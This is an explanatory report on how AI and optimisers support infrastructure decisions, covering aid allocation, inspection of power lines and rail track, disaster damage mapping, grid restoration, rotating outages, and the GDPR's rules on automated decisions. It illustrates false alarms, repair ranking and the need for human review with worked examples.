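According to WFP, these four tools plan the movement of food and do not select the families who receive it. WFP's *Every meal counts* describes a separate use of AI, which is to search lists of recipients for duplicates. A family that has fled its home may register twice, perhaps with its name spelled differently or in another language. Removing a real duplicate frees food for someone else. But if the software confuses two families with similar names and staff delete one of them, that family loses its food. Deleting a family from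 the list, like deleting ration cards in India, is a decision over people and needs much stronger checks than changing a truck route.

The two kinds of decision still affect each other. If a cheaper mix of foods cuts the cost per person by 12 percent, as in Iraq, the same budget can feed about 14 percent more people. WFP could instead use the savings to give its current recipients larger rations. The evaluation found that funding shortages had already forced WFP to balance the number of people it helped against how much aid they received and how often. An optimiser can calculate what the budget would provide under each option, but officials have to choose between them.

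## Inspecting equipment and ranking repairs

A power company or railway has far more equipment than its staff can examine closely, and it usually finds more faults than it can fix at once. AI can search images and sensor readings for likely faults, much as the listening sensors on water pipes detect leaks. It can also suggest which repairs to do first.

### From a photograph to a repair

On a power line, the stretch of wire between two poles or towers is called a span. A typical inspection works like this:

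1. A drone photographs each span and records the location and date.
2. An image-recognition model looks for signs of damage, such as a cracked insulator, and gives each one a score. It flags the span if the score is above a threshold.
3. An engineer looks at the picture, since a shadow or bird droppings can resemble a crack, and may send someone to check.
4. If the defect is real, the engineer decides how urgent it is and issues a work order, which tells a crew what to fix and by when.
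5. The crew records what it found and did, even if nothing was wrong.

Without the last step, the company cannot tell how many flags were false alarms. It also needs to check some spans the software did not flag, or it will learn about missed defects only when something breaks.

The same steps apply to other equipment, but the data and checks differ.

| Equipment | Data | What the software looks for | How people confirm it |
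|---|---|---|---|
| Power lines | Photographs and heat images | Cracked insulators, hot joints, branches near wires | Closer photographs or a climb |
| Bridges | Photographs, vibration and strain readings | Cracks, rust, changes in how the bridge moves | An engineer measures the damage and judges whether it weakens the bridge |
| Railway track | Laser and camera measurements from a train | Rails that are uneven, out of line or the wrong distance apart | An inspector measures the track |
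| Gas pipelines | Magnetic readings from a device that travels inside the pipe | Places where the wall has become thin | A crew digs down and measures the wall |

An engineer can check a photograph in a minute, but digging up a gas pipeline to check it may take days, so a pipeline company can tolerate far fewer false alarms. Finding a crack in a bridge is often easier than deciding whether it matters, which depends on the loads that part of the bridge carries.

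Large electricity companies can try out several AI tools, while small ones usually buy a finished product and have little power to get it changed, according to *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025). Dairyland Power Cooperative in the United States built its own language-model system, VoltWrite, and now offers it to other rural cooperatives. In one use, field inspectors wear augmented-reality glasses linked to the system. Stewart and colleagues also warn that models need tuning to the place where they will work, since a model trained on steel towers in a desert may do badly on wooden poles in a snowy forest.

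### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company has 10,000 spans, of which 100 are defective. Its detector finds 90 percent of the defects and wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound spans. It therefore flags 90 defective spans and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones, so only about 15 percent of its 585 flags are correct.

In general, if $r$ is the share of spans that are defective, $d$ the share of defects the detector finds and $f$ the share of sound spans it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are correct is:

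$$\frac{r\,d}{r\,d + (1-r)\,f}$$

The result depends heavily on how common defects are. The table uses the same detector throughout.

| Defective spans out of 10,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

Suppose a vendor tests its detector on pictures, half of which show a defect, and truthfully reports that 95 percent of the flags were correct. If a customer uses the same detector on 10,000 spans with 100 defects, most of the flags will be false alarms, because sound spans far outnumber defective ones. Buyers should therefore ask for results from an ordinary stretch of line.

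A detector can be very useful even if only 15 percent of its flags are correct. Checking 585 spans is much less work than checking 10,000, and it finds 90 of the 100 defects. An engineer who reviews the pictures first can save more visits. If the engineer keeps 95 percent of the real defects and dismisses 90 percent of the false alarms, crews will make about 135 visits, and about 63 percent of them will find a defect. The engineer will also have dismissed four or five real defects.

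The detector also missed 10 defects among the 9,415 spans it did not flag. The company's regular patrols may find them later, but if it cancels those patrols because it has a detector, some of the defects may remain until they cause a failure.

### Which repair comes first

Engineers usually rank repairs by risk, which is the probability of a failure multiplied by its consequence:

$$R = p \times C$$

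A power company might measure the consequence in customer-hours without power, which is the number of customers cut off multiplied by the length of the outage. The figures below are invented.

| Repair | Chance of failure this year | Customer-hours lost in a failure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn joint on the main line into a town | 2% | 40,000 | 800 |
| Rotten pole on a rural line | 20% | 1,500 | 300 |
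| Cracked insulator on the line to a hospital | 1% | 10,000 | 100 |

The pole is ten times as likely to fail as the joint, but it comes second because fewer people depend on it. If replacing the joint costs 20,000 euros and replacing the pole costs 1,000, the pole comes first when repairs are ranked by expected loss avoided per euro. The hospital comes last in the table because it counts as a single customer when losses are measured in customer-hours. People have to decide how much more an hour without power matters there, just as they have to put a value on a missing pack of medicine.

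Missing records can distort the probabilities. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 poles, 50 of them rotten. Inspectors check every pole in the north and find 45 of the rotten ones. In the south, which has had little money for inspections, they check 200 poles and find 9 rotten ones. A program that divides the recorded defects by the total number of poles estimates that 4.5 percent of northern poles are rotten but only 0.9 percent of southern ones. The south appears five times as safe because inspectors haven't checked most of its poles. If the company then sends its crews north, they collect more records there, and the gap grows.

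Dividing by the number of poles inspected gives 4.5 percent in both districts. The southern figure may still be wrong if inspectors there checked only the poles near a road. A company can reduce the problem by treating an uninspected pole as unknown rather than sound, estimating its condition from its age and material, and reserving some inspections for a random sample in every district. It can also show the date of the last inspection beside each score. Otherwise, even a list of only equipment can affect people unequally, because people in the south will have more power cuts.

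### How machines and people inspect track

The most detailed recent comparison of automated and human inspection comes from railways. US safety rules normally require a visual inspection of busy main lines twice a week. Inspectors walk along the track or drive on it in a road vehicle with extra rail wheels, looking for problems such as loose fasteners, damaged ties (the beams under the rails) and washed-out ballast (the stones under the track).

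Automated track inspection mostly measures track geometry. Lasers and cameras on a locomotive or rail car measure the distance between the rails, their height and their alignment under the weight of a train. The railway CSX planned to use 12 such systems, nine of them in unstaffed boxcars, on more than 4,500 miles of track from July 2026, according to FreightWaves' *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests*.

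FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections* explains that railways can use as much automated inspection as they like, but need a waiver, a temporary exemption from the rules, to cut visual inspections. Both sides support adding automated inspections, so the dispute is about whether they can replace visual ones.

An invented example shows why this matters. If inspections take place every $T$ days and each has a probability $p$ of finding a certain defect, the average time between the defect's appearance and its discovery is:

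$$T\left(\frac{1}{p}-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Suppose an inspector spots a loose bolt on half of visits and a slight widening of the track on 2 percent. A monthly automated inspection detects the widening 95 percent of the time but never the bolt.

| Inspection schedule | Average delay for the loose bolt | Average delay for the wider track |
|---|---|---|
| Visual twice a week | about 5 days | nearly 6 months |
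| Visual twice a week, plus monthly automated | about 5 days | just over 2 weeks |
| Visual once a week, plus monthly automated | more than 10 days | just over 2 weeks |

The added automated inspection detects the widening months earlier without reducing safety. Removing a visual inspection then doubles the delay for the bolt. Whether the third schedule is safer than the first depends on how many dangerous defects of each kind there are and how quickly they get worse.

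### The railways' case for fewer visual inspections

In April 2025, the Association of American Railroads asked to cut visual inspections from twice a week to twice a month on track that also had a monthly automated inspection. Its *TGMS Waiver Petition* (Gordon, 2025) cites a court's account of tests at the railway BNSF, in which automated inspection found 200 defects for every one that visual inspection found. In pilot programmes across the industry, geometry defects fell by 92 percent, from 3.08 to 0.24 per 100 miles. Gordon adds that inspectors would spend less time on active tracks, where they risk injury, and that trains would have fewer delays. *Expanding automated track inspection can improve rail safety*, a comment by the Reason Foundation, a think tank that supports the waiver, reports that inspections occupied the track for about a quarter less time in the pilots after visual checks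 dropped to once a week.

The Association of American Railroads accepts that people are better at inspecting vegetation and complicated parts such as turnouts, where trains change tracks. It argues in *How Autonomous Track Inspection Improves Freight Rail Safety* that problems with ballast, ties and spikes typically also change the track's geometry, so inspection machines can detect them. That may be true, but an inspector might see the damage before the rails move.

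The 92 percent fall is good evidence for adding automated inspections but much weaker evidence for removing visual ones, because several railways always did at least the required number of visual inspections during the pilots.

### The unions' case for keeping them

The track workers' union, BMWED, wants more automated inspection in addition to the existing visual checks. It says machines can detect only 26 percent of all track defects. *Transportation Labor Opposes Rail Industry's Dangerous Push to Weaken Track Inspections* (2025), from the Transportation Trades Department, a federation of transport unions, instead gives the figure as 26 percent of the *types* of defect that a person can find. The share of actual defects could be much higher or lower, since some types are far more common than others.

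The unions also argue that inspectors notice problems before they become defects. Union officials told The Gazette that frequent visits help inspectors get to know their section and spot small changes, and fewer visits could also weaken their skills. BMWED's *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026) adds that inspectors consider traffic, recent weather and known trouble spots when deciding which problems are urgent. With automated inspection, managers and engineers who may never have seen the track make more of those decisions from computer reports.

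Human inspectors can miss defects too. In 2021 a passenger train derailed in Joplin, Montana, killing three people and injuring 49. US accident investigators blamed the derailment partly on track defects that BNSF's inspector probably missed because of his workload, according to The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents*. Automated measurements might help such an inspector decide where to look, but not if the company then gave him more track to cover.

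### What the regulator allowed

In 2024 the US rail regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), proposed requiring some railways to add automated inspections. Its proposed rule, *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024), said that this technology was not a substitute for visual inspection. In December 2025, however, the FRA (2025) granted a five-year waiver that allows railways to replace one of the two weekly visual inspections. The railways had asked for a much larger cut, but the FRA wants a year of results before it considers going further.

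The conditions make people check what the machines report:

- The railway must measure the track automatically at least once a month.
- A trained person must review the data. For example, a gap where two rails cross can look like a sudden widening of the track.
- Staff must check every remaining defect on the ground. They must protect trains from the most serious ones as soon as the reviewer confirms the data, and from all others within 24 hours. They can do this by lowering the speed limit.
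- If a group of lines has more than 2 geometry defects per 100 miles tested, or more than 0.1 serious ones, it must go back to two visual inspections a week until the numbers improve.
- Railways must report inspections, defects, missed sections and derailments every month.

These rules are stricter than the railways' proposal, which would have allowed twice as many defects and let a line exceed the limits for two months in a row before visual inspections increased. The rules still have two weaknesses. The 24 hours start only when someone has reviewed the data, although the review must be prompt. Railways can also propose how to group their lines, so a bad line can pass if the others in its group have few defects. For example, if one of five 100-mile lines has 8 defects and the others have none, the group averages 1.6 defects per 100 miles and passes, even though the worst line has four times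 the permitted rate.

### The first results from 2026

Union Pacific began using the waiver in March 2026, and BNSF began on its southern lines in April. BMWED counted the defects in the records the two companies had submitted beforehand.

| Railway | All defects found by inspectors | Geometry defects found by inspectors | Defects found by automated inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
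| Union Pacific | 645 | 16 | 35 |

The union emphasises that inspectors found about ten times as many defects as the machines did at BNSF and 18 times as many at Union Pacific. But the machines are designed to find only geometry defects, and they found 4.6 times as many of those as inspectors did at BNSF and about twice as many at Union Pacific. These ratios are far below 200 to one, and they may still be too high because the records include repeated detections of the same defect. Although the machines found more geometry defects overall at BNSF, they found 10 of the most serious ones, while inspectors found at least 42.

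Union Pacific's *What Data Shows About Modern Track Inspections and Rail Safety* (2026) reports that automated inspection found more than 200 geometry defects on its waiver routes between March and September, five times as many as visual inspection. It adds that routine maintenance could safely deal with 96 percent of the defects inspectors found on those routes. This is a fair objection to comparing totals, since a worn fastener may matter less than a badly aligned rail. But the other 4 percent could include defects that would derail a train, and the company does not say how many of that 4 percent the machines also found.

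Both sides also cite derailments. According to BMWED, Union Pacific reported three on its waiver routes in little more than the first month, but the union does not give their causes. Union Pacific says track problems have caused none. Both statements can be true, because trains also derail for other reasons. A few months is also too short to measure a change in such rare events.

The automated inspections also had gaps. BNSF reported more than 1,000 untested miles in its first month, according to BMWED. The union also says that inspectors at both railways found defects on track the machines had measured. The machines did not necessarily miss these defects, since some may have developed later or been of a kind the machines do not measure.

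It is also unclear how much the railways have cut visual inspections. BMWED says it has confirmation that Union Pacific and BNSF reduced them to once a week, but Union Pacific says it still inspects more than the waiver requires. Norfolk Southern has had a waiver since August 2026 for track near Altoona, Pennsylvania, where trains derailed that month and again in October. The company says it has not reduced visual inspections there, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026), so the derailments are not evidence against replacing them, nor would a good safety record on such track be evidence in favour. The Federal Railroad Administration requires each railway to report how much it has reduced visual inspections, and will not accept data from those that made no reduction as proof that fewer inspections are safe.

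The *Secure Tracks Act*, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would require visual inspections at least twice a week on main lines above the lowest speed classes, however well the automated systems perform.

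## Restoring services after a disaster

A storm can damage hundreds of power lines in one night and block the roads that repair crews need. The utility then has to rank its repairs with much less time and information than usual. Recovery usually goes like this:

1. Before the storm, a model estimates how much damage to expect and where.
2. The utility moves crews and spare parts closer to those places.
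3. Afterwards, satellites, aircraft or drones photograph the area, and software maps the likely damage.
4. Crews check the damage on the ground.
5. An optimiser proposes an order of repairs, and dispatchers change it as reports come in.

### Placing crews before the storm

A damage forecast combines predicted wind and rain with records of trees, equipment and past power cuts. Because the storm may still change course, the utility needs a placement that works reasonably well for many possible storms.

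*Multi-agent Power Grid Restoration Under Uncertainty Considering Coupled Transportation-Power Networks* (2025) presents an optimiser for restoring power after a disaster. It generates scenarios with different damage, repair times and blocked roads, then places crews for line repair, transformer replacement and tree clearing based on all the scenarios.

Suppose a storm is approaching two towns served by a utility with one tree-clearing crew. There is a 60 percent chance that the storm hits the northern town and cuts off 4,000 customers, and a 40 percent chance that it hits the southern town and cuts off 10,000. The crew needs one hour to reach the damage if it waits in the town that is hit and four hours if it waits in the other. On average, outages during the crew's travel total 18,400 customer-hours if it waits in the north and 13,600 if it waits in the south. The crew should therefore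 wait in the south, even though the storm is more likely to hit the north.

This is a model study, so it does not show how much time such a program would save in a real storm. *Operator-in-the-Loop Rolling Dispatch for Damage-Assessment Crews Under Partial Storm Information* (2025), on sending out crews to survey damage, also leaves tests on a broader range of storms to future work.

### Mapping damage from above

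Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *HASTE*, describe a Microsoft tool that maps damaged buildings. In its main method, an analyst outlines some damaged buildings, intact buildings and background on a satellite image taken after the disaster. The software trains a small model on those examples, and the model labels every pixel in the image. The software then lays an existing map of building outlines over the result and calculates a damage score for each building $b$:

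$$d_b = \frac{\text{pixels in } b \text{ that the model labels damaged}}{\text{valid pixels in } b}$$

If a roof covers 400 valid pixels and the model labels 100 of them as damaged, the building's damage score is 25 percent. People choose the score at which a building counts as damaged. A lower threshold catches more damage but causes more false alarms. One round of labelling, training and review takes one to two hours.

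A faster method uses a vision model already trained on other images to turn the image of each building into a list of numbers. An analyst clicks on a few damaged and intact buildings, and a simple statistical formula then scores the rest for damage in seconds.

HASTE starts over for each disaster because models trained on past disasters are less accurate on new ones. A model trained to recognise roofs torn off by a hurricane may not recognise concrete floors flattened by an earthquake. Building materials also differ between regions, and satellites differ in resolution and viewing angle.

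In *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025) trained eight models to assess damage in drone images from six disasters. They then tested the models on four new disasters, including a wildfire and a tornado. The best model scored 0.554 on a measure that combines missed damage and false alarms across five damage levels. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scored 0.175.

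Roads are harder to assess than buildings. A model can look for water, debris or missing surface in each stretch of road, but a single 20-metre gap makes a 10-kilometre road impassable, so the software also has to work out which places trucks can still reach. Microsoft has mapped flooding and damaged infrastructure in individual disasters, but Robinson and colleagues still list road damage as future work for HASTE.

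### Accuracy in Jamaica, Madagascar and Venezuela

Microsoft used this approach after Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025 and Cyclone Gezani hit Toamasina, Madagascar, in February 2026. The table gives the accuracy that Robinson and colleagues estimated from samples of buildings.

| Area | Images | Share of damaged buildings found | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black River, Jamaica | Satellite | 96% | 82% |
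| Montego Bay, Jamaica | Satellite | 86% | 71% |
| St. Elizabeth, Jamaica | Aircraft | 76% | 91% |
| Toamasina, February | Satellite | 97% | 79% |
| Toamasina, March | Satellite | 83% | 87% |

These figures leave out buildings hidden by clouds, which were 65,000 of the 110,000 in Black River and 17,000 of the 61,000 in Montego Bay. A relief agency that treated hidden buildings as intact could overlook most of Black River. Radar works through clouds, and Microsoft has used it in some disasters.

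The percentages also measure agreement with people who looked at the images, not with inspectors on the ground. After a tornado in Mississippi in 2023, a field survey showed that an earlier version of the workflow had found 80 percent of the damaged buildings. The result was much worse for health facilities after that year's earthquakes in Turkey. An independent study that Robinson and colleagues cite found that Microsoft's map correctly cleared 94 percent of the undamaged facilities but identified only 43 percent of the damaged ones. A satellite cannot see cracked walls under an intact roof, and the software did not count rubble that had fallen outside a building's outline. Such a map can help crews decide where to go first, but it cannot show that a building is safe. (Using it to decide which households receive aid would be a decision over people.)

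After the earthquakes in Venezuela in June 2026, HASTE flagged 8,400 of about 72,000 buildings as damaged, and clouds hid another 3,000. Robinson and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the damage map.

Microsoft says its maps reach relief organisations within hours to days, but it counts from when the images become available. The clearest example is the 2023 wildfire in Lahaina, Hawaii, where images arrived at 9 a.m. and the map was ready by 1 p.m. Robinson and colleagues do not give exact delivery times for the disasters in 2025 and 2026.

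Drones can fly below the clouds, but their images take a long time to reach the people who need them. After Hurricanes Debby and Helene in Florida in 2024, Manzini and colleagues' best model assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes, but weak wireless connections delayed the results. Building outlines that did not line up with the images also cut the model's performance by at least 39 percent until people corrected the outlines. In other recent disasters, drone teams had collected 47 to 369 gigabytes of images a day, which someone often had to deliver by hand.

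The researchers checked every result before they sent it to emergency managers. They later trained 91 disaster workers to use the system. The workers asked only one question about how the researchers had evaluated the model, and mostly wanted results that would fit their existing software. Once the researchers stop checking the maps, users will need to ask about accuracy themselves.

### Choosing the next repair

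Suppose one crew has two repairs to do. Repair A takes 5 hours and restores power to 1,000 customers. Repair B takes 1 hour and restores power to 300.

A crew has two repairs to make. Repair A takes 5 hours and restores power to 1,000 customers, while repair B takes 1 hour and restores it to 300. If the crew does B first, 300 customers wait 1 hour and 1,000 wait 6 hours, a total of 6,300 customer-hours. If it does A first, 1,000 customers wait 5 hours and 300 wait 6 hours, a total of 6,800. B should therefore go first, although A helps more people. When one crew makes independent repairs, it minimizes total waiting time by starting with the repair that restores the most customers per hour of work, which here is 300 for B and 200 for A.

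Now suppose that A also restores a hospital. The result depends on how many ordinary customers the hospital counts as.

| Weight of the hospital | B first | A first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 customers | 6,900 | 7,300 | B first |
| 500 customers | 9,300 | 9,300 | Equal |
| 1,000 customers | 12,300 | 11,800 | A first |

The order changes at a weight of 500. People have to set the weight, as in the earlier ranking of repairs, or they might set a deadline instead. If the hospital's generator has fuel for five and a half hours, doing A first keeps the hospital running, while doing B first leaves it without power for half an hour.

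The order also depends on what crews find on the ground and how the grid is laid out. If A turns out to need only two hours, it restores 500 customers an hour and should go first even without the hospital. If B's customers get their power through the line that A repairs, fixing B first restores nobody for six hours. Dispatchers cannot see either problem on a damage map, so they need to be able to change the program's data as well as its recommended order.

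### Restarting a collapsed grid

After a storm, a utility can usually reconnect repaired lines to a working grid, but after a complete blackout, operators have to rebuild the grid itself in steps.

More than 50 million people in mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the final report of the official investigation, which a panel of 49 experts carried out for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies. The voltage rose too high and generators disconnected, which raised the voltage further and made more generators disconnect.

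Spanish operators could lower the voltage with shunt reactors, but they had to switch them by hand. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), only about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. The first major loss of generation came 27 seconds before the final collapse, which was too little time for an advisory system to help. The panel recommends controlling the reactors automatically.

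Restarting a grid is slow because most power stations need electricity to start their pumps, fans and controls. They can get it from a neighbouring grid or from a black-start station, which can start without outside power. Many black-start stations are hydroelectric plants. The station first supplies a small area, called an island, and operators gradually add lines and generators. AEMO (2025), Australia's grid operator, explains that they must also add demand, including ordinary customers, to match generation as it increases. Finally, operators join the islands.

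AEMC's *Draft Determination* (2025), an Australian regulatory document, describes three stages of restoring power: first stable islands within the grid, then the remaining lines and power stations, and then the remaining customers. A home can therefore be without power for hours after its nearest substation has power again.

Spain and Portugal restored power using both black-start stations and electricity from their neighbours. The table uses Spanish time and combines a preliminary timeline from ENTSO-E (2025) with demand figures from the Spanish grid company Red Eléctrica (2025), Enlit World and Strategic Energy (2025).

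| Time | Progress |
|---|---|
| 12:44 | France supplies power to Spain over a first line |
| 13:04 | The link between Spain and Morocco works again |
| By about 13:30 | Several Spanish hydroelectric plants have begun black starts |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black-start plants succeed after failed attempts |
| 18:36 | A first line connects the Spanish and Portuguese grids |
| 19:37 | Spain reports that about a fifth of demand is back |
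| Midnight | 61 percent of demand in mainland Spain is back |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is fully restored |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is fully restored |
| 07:00 | 99.95 percent of Spanish demand is back |

Klaus Kaschnitz, one of the panel's two leaders, called the recovery from the blackout "quite rapid", according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. Spain had eight electrical islands running by 15:30, but some lines tripped repeatedly, according to Power Peak Digest. Attempts to build islands failed in Galicia, Andalusia and four other areas, which had to wait for power from their neighbours.

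If a turbine fails to start, software could quickly recalculate which neighbouring area should supply power instead, though it cannot start the turbine itself. It could also simulate each switching step in advance to check for problems. For example, connecting a long line with little demand at the other end can raise the voltage enough to trip the line again.

Forecasts might also help operators manage solar power. Power Magazine reports that operators could not see enough of the small generators on local networks, and that renewable generation they could not control made some islands unstable. Suppose a district uses 30 megawatts at midday and its rooftop panels produce 20, so that before the blackout the grid operator saw a demand of only 10. When the district is reconnected, the panels may take several minutes to start. The island has to supply the full 30 megawatts until they do, and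 then demand drops by 20. In an island with only 100 megawatts of generation, either unexpected change could cause another collapse. A model could predict both changes from the weather and the number of panels, but the operator still could not switch off panels that have no remote control.

These uses of AI are plausible. The panel's recommendations on restoration, as Power Magazine lists them, include realistic black-start tests and joint training at least every three years, and clear rules for reconnecting solar power, but they do not call for AI. Black-start stations that worked at the first attempt would probably have saved more time than faster planning.

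### When phones and data links fail

Voice communication also failed at local network companies and power stations during the restart, although the national grid operators' own systems kept working. An operator cannot carry out even a good plan if they cannot reach the power station.

During the blackout in Spain and Portugal, mobile networks failed gradually as their batteries ran down. GSMA, the mobile industry's association, reports that small sites went offline within half an hour, and that about 12 percent of users on the worst-affected operator had no service after two hours. At the peak, more than half of mobile users in some Spanish regions had no signal, according to TelecomLead's *Power supply now the decisive battleground for mobile network resilience*. Base stations in Portugal have batteries for two to eight hours, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable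 across the Iberian Peninsula*, but the blackout there lasted up to 12 hours. Some important sites also have generators. Lusa's *Portugal* (2025) reports that calls to the emergency number were severely restricted on fixed lines but worked where at least one mobile network was available.

The internet itself kept running. Internet Society's *When the Lights Went Out* describes how traffic at four exchange points, where networks connect to one another, fell by 33 to 70 percent within minutes, while routers and data centres continued to work. An AI service in a data centre could therefore have been running normally while a repair crew had no way to reach it. HASTE depends on such a connection, since it stores its images and trains its main model on remote computers. (Even with working connections, many utilities could lose the same cloud service at once.)

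A utility can reduce this risk by keeping its planning software, grid model and latest damage map on computers in the control room, with their own backup power. Crews can carry maps and job lists that work offline. But the software still needs readings from substations and reports from crews. Without them, it might send a crew to a line another crew has already fixed, or base its plan on a power station that has stopped again. Staff then have to work from radio reports and written procedures, which they need to practise beforehand.

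The panel recommends that grid operators and important power stations have enough backup power to make voice calls and send equipment readings for at least 24 hours without relying on public networks. That would have been long enough for the Iberian blackout, but a hurricane can cut power for weeks, so utilities in storm areas also need a way to refuel or recharge their communications equipment.

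## When allocating goods becomes a decision over people

When a crew repairs one power line first, the customers on the other line wait longer, even if the program that proposed the order has no information about them. Most of the software described so far affects people in this way, because it plans where packs, tonnes and megawatts go. If every such effect counted as a decision over people, officials would have to make almost every infrastructure choice themselves. But if no such effect counted, a utility could give software power over households just by removing their names from the data.

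### The case for separating goods from people

Routing medicine to clinics is a clear example of a decision about goods alone. The optimiser uses each clinic's code, stock and forecast demand. It has no patient records, so it cannot favour one patient over another. A nurse talks to the patients and decides who gets the medicine.

Governments treat general choices differently from individual ones. When a parliament cuts a health budget by 5 percent, many patients are worse off, but none of them can demand a hearing. A hospital that refuses to treat a particular patient owes that patient a reason. Dividing stock among clinics is much more like setting the budget than refusing a patient.

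Human judgement of individuals would also add little here. Sierra Leone's system plans deliveries for more than a thousand health facilities, and an official who redid the plan by hand would have no more information about the patients than the program has.

### The case against separating them

Winner (1980) argues in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that the design or arrangement of a technical system can settle a dispute within a community, much as a law would. One of his examples is a mechanical tomato harvester used in California. It was expensive and suited large farms, so many small growers went out of business, although nobody had designed it to harm them.

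The same can happen when a ministry divides a scarce medicine. In the earlier two-clinic example, the clinic with unpredictable demand went short because of the program's objective, although no official had decided that its patients mattered less.

A clinic's code can also stand for a person. If only one patient at a village clinic takes a certain epilepsy drug, a plan to send the clinic none of the drug is a decision about that patient, even though the program processes only a clinic code and a quantity of zero.

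Winner shows that allocation is political, so someone accountable should choose the priorities. A judgment about an individual also calls for reasons, a hearing and an appeal, but Winner's argument does not establish that every allocation is such a judgment.

### Sharing out a power shortage

When a power shortage lasts for hours, a grid operator can spread it over many customers with rotating outages. Local electricity companies cut off one group of circuits, restore it after a while and cut off the next. They exempt circuits that supply hospitals, waterworks and other critical services.

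Suppose demand is 1,000 MW, 40 percent of it is exempt, and the operator has to cut 200 MW for six hours. The customers who use the other 600 MW share the cut, so a third of them are without power at any moment, and each loses two hours. If 60 percent is exempt, the customers who share the cut use only 400 MW, and each loses three hours.

In general, if $T$ is the length of the shortage in hours, $S$ the amount to cut, $D$ the total demand and $e$ the exempt share, each non-exempt customer loses this many hours:

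$$h = \frac{T\,S}{D\,(1-e)}$$

| Exempt share | Demand that shares the cut | Hours lost per non-exempt customer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 MW | 1.2 |
| 40% | 600 MW | 2 |
| 60% | 400 MW | 3 |
| 80% | 200 MW | 6 |

Exemptions do not reduce the shortage. Raising the exempt share from 40 to 60 percent spares the newly exempt customers two hours of outage each, but adds an hour each for the customers who remain non-exempt, a group twice as large. At 80 percent the outages stop rotating, because the operator has to keep every non-exempt circuit off for the full six hours. Above 80 percent, the operator cannot cut enough load without breaking an exemption.

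Operators usually switch whole circuits, so exempting one customer from outages also protects its neighbours. If a hospital uses 2 MW on a circuit that carries 10, the other 8 MW go to homes and shops that keep their power only because of where they are. Software can help by sharing outage hours evenly and by showing officials how much outage time each new exemption adds for everyone else, but it cannot work out who deserves an exemption.

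### The incomplete list in Texas

In February 2021, extreme cold disabled power stations across Texas. For more than two days, ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, was short an average of 34,000 MW of generation, nearly half its record winter demand, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). (FERC is the US federal energy regulator, and NERC sets reliability standards for the grid.) ERCOT ordered 20,000 MW of rotating outages, and more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*. The outages did not rotate for people who were without power that long, probably because such a large cut left too few circuits to swap, as in the last row of the table.

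The lists of exempt customers were also incomplete. Many Texan power stations burn natural gas, and the sites that produce and process the gas need electricity. Most of the sites investigators surveyed had no protection from the outages, according to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021). Cutting power to these sites reduced the gas supply and left power stations short of fuel. ERCOT had not anticipated this, according to MMUA's *Final Report Released on February Electric Grid Outages*.

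One missing entry can do a lot of damage. Suppose it is a gas plant that uses 5 MW and supplies fuel for 200 MW of generation. Disconnecting the plant saves 5 MW but removes 200 MW of supply, so operators have to disconnect another 195 MW of customers. A program that ranked circuits by number of customers would count the plant as one customer.

The main cause of the crisis was frozen equipment at power stations, followed by frozen equipment at gas sites, according to FOX Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators, gas facilities*. The incomplete lists did not start it. FERC found that 60 percent of the gas-fired generating units with fuel problems had already failed, reduced their output or been unable to start by 14 February, the day before the rotating outages began. How much the outages added is unknown, partly because nobody had identified many of the critical gas sites.

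People chose the circuits in Texas, and an optimiser with the same lists could have made the same mistake. AI might have been more useful months earlier comparing maps of gas sites and power lines to find sites missing from the lists. Gas companies could then have confirmed which of them mattered.

### When a score counts as a decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter about decisions on individuals. Article 22 generally prohibits fully automated decisions that use personal data and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, as the National Law Review explains. Mondaq's *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU decision on SHUFA* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

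A company might try to avoid Article 22 by letting software calculate a score and having an employee sign the decision. The leading case on this is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to pay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

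The Court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it to enter, carry out or end a contract with the person (quoted by the law firm Michalsons). If only the lender's refusal counted, people would struggle to find out how their score was calculated, because the lender often does not know. Boardman concludes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that Article 22 therefore applies to the credit agency as well as the lender.

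Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this ruling was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22. The ruling did not ban scoring. The Court sent the case back to a German court to decide whether a national exemption allowed SCHUFA's scores.

The ruling matters for advisory systems in infrastructure. Suppose a water company buys a program that scores customers with unpaid bills, and staff disconnect nearly every household with a high score. The score is then plausibly the decision, even though an employee approves each disconnection. The Court set no percentage of recommendations that staff must reject for the score to count as advice, but one in three looks like enough and one in a thousand does not.

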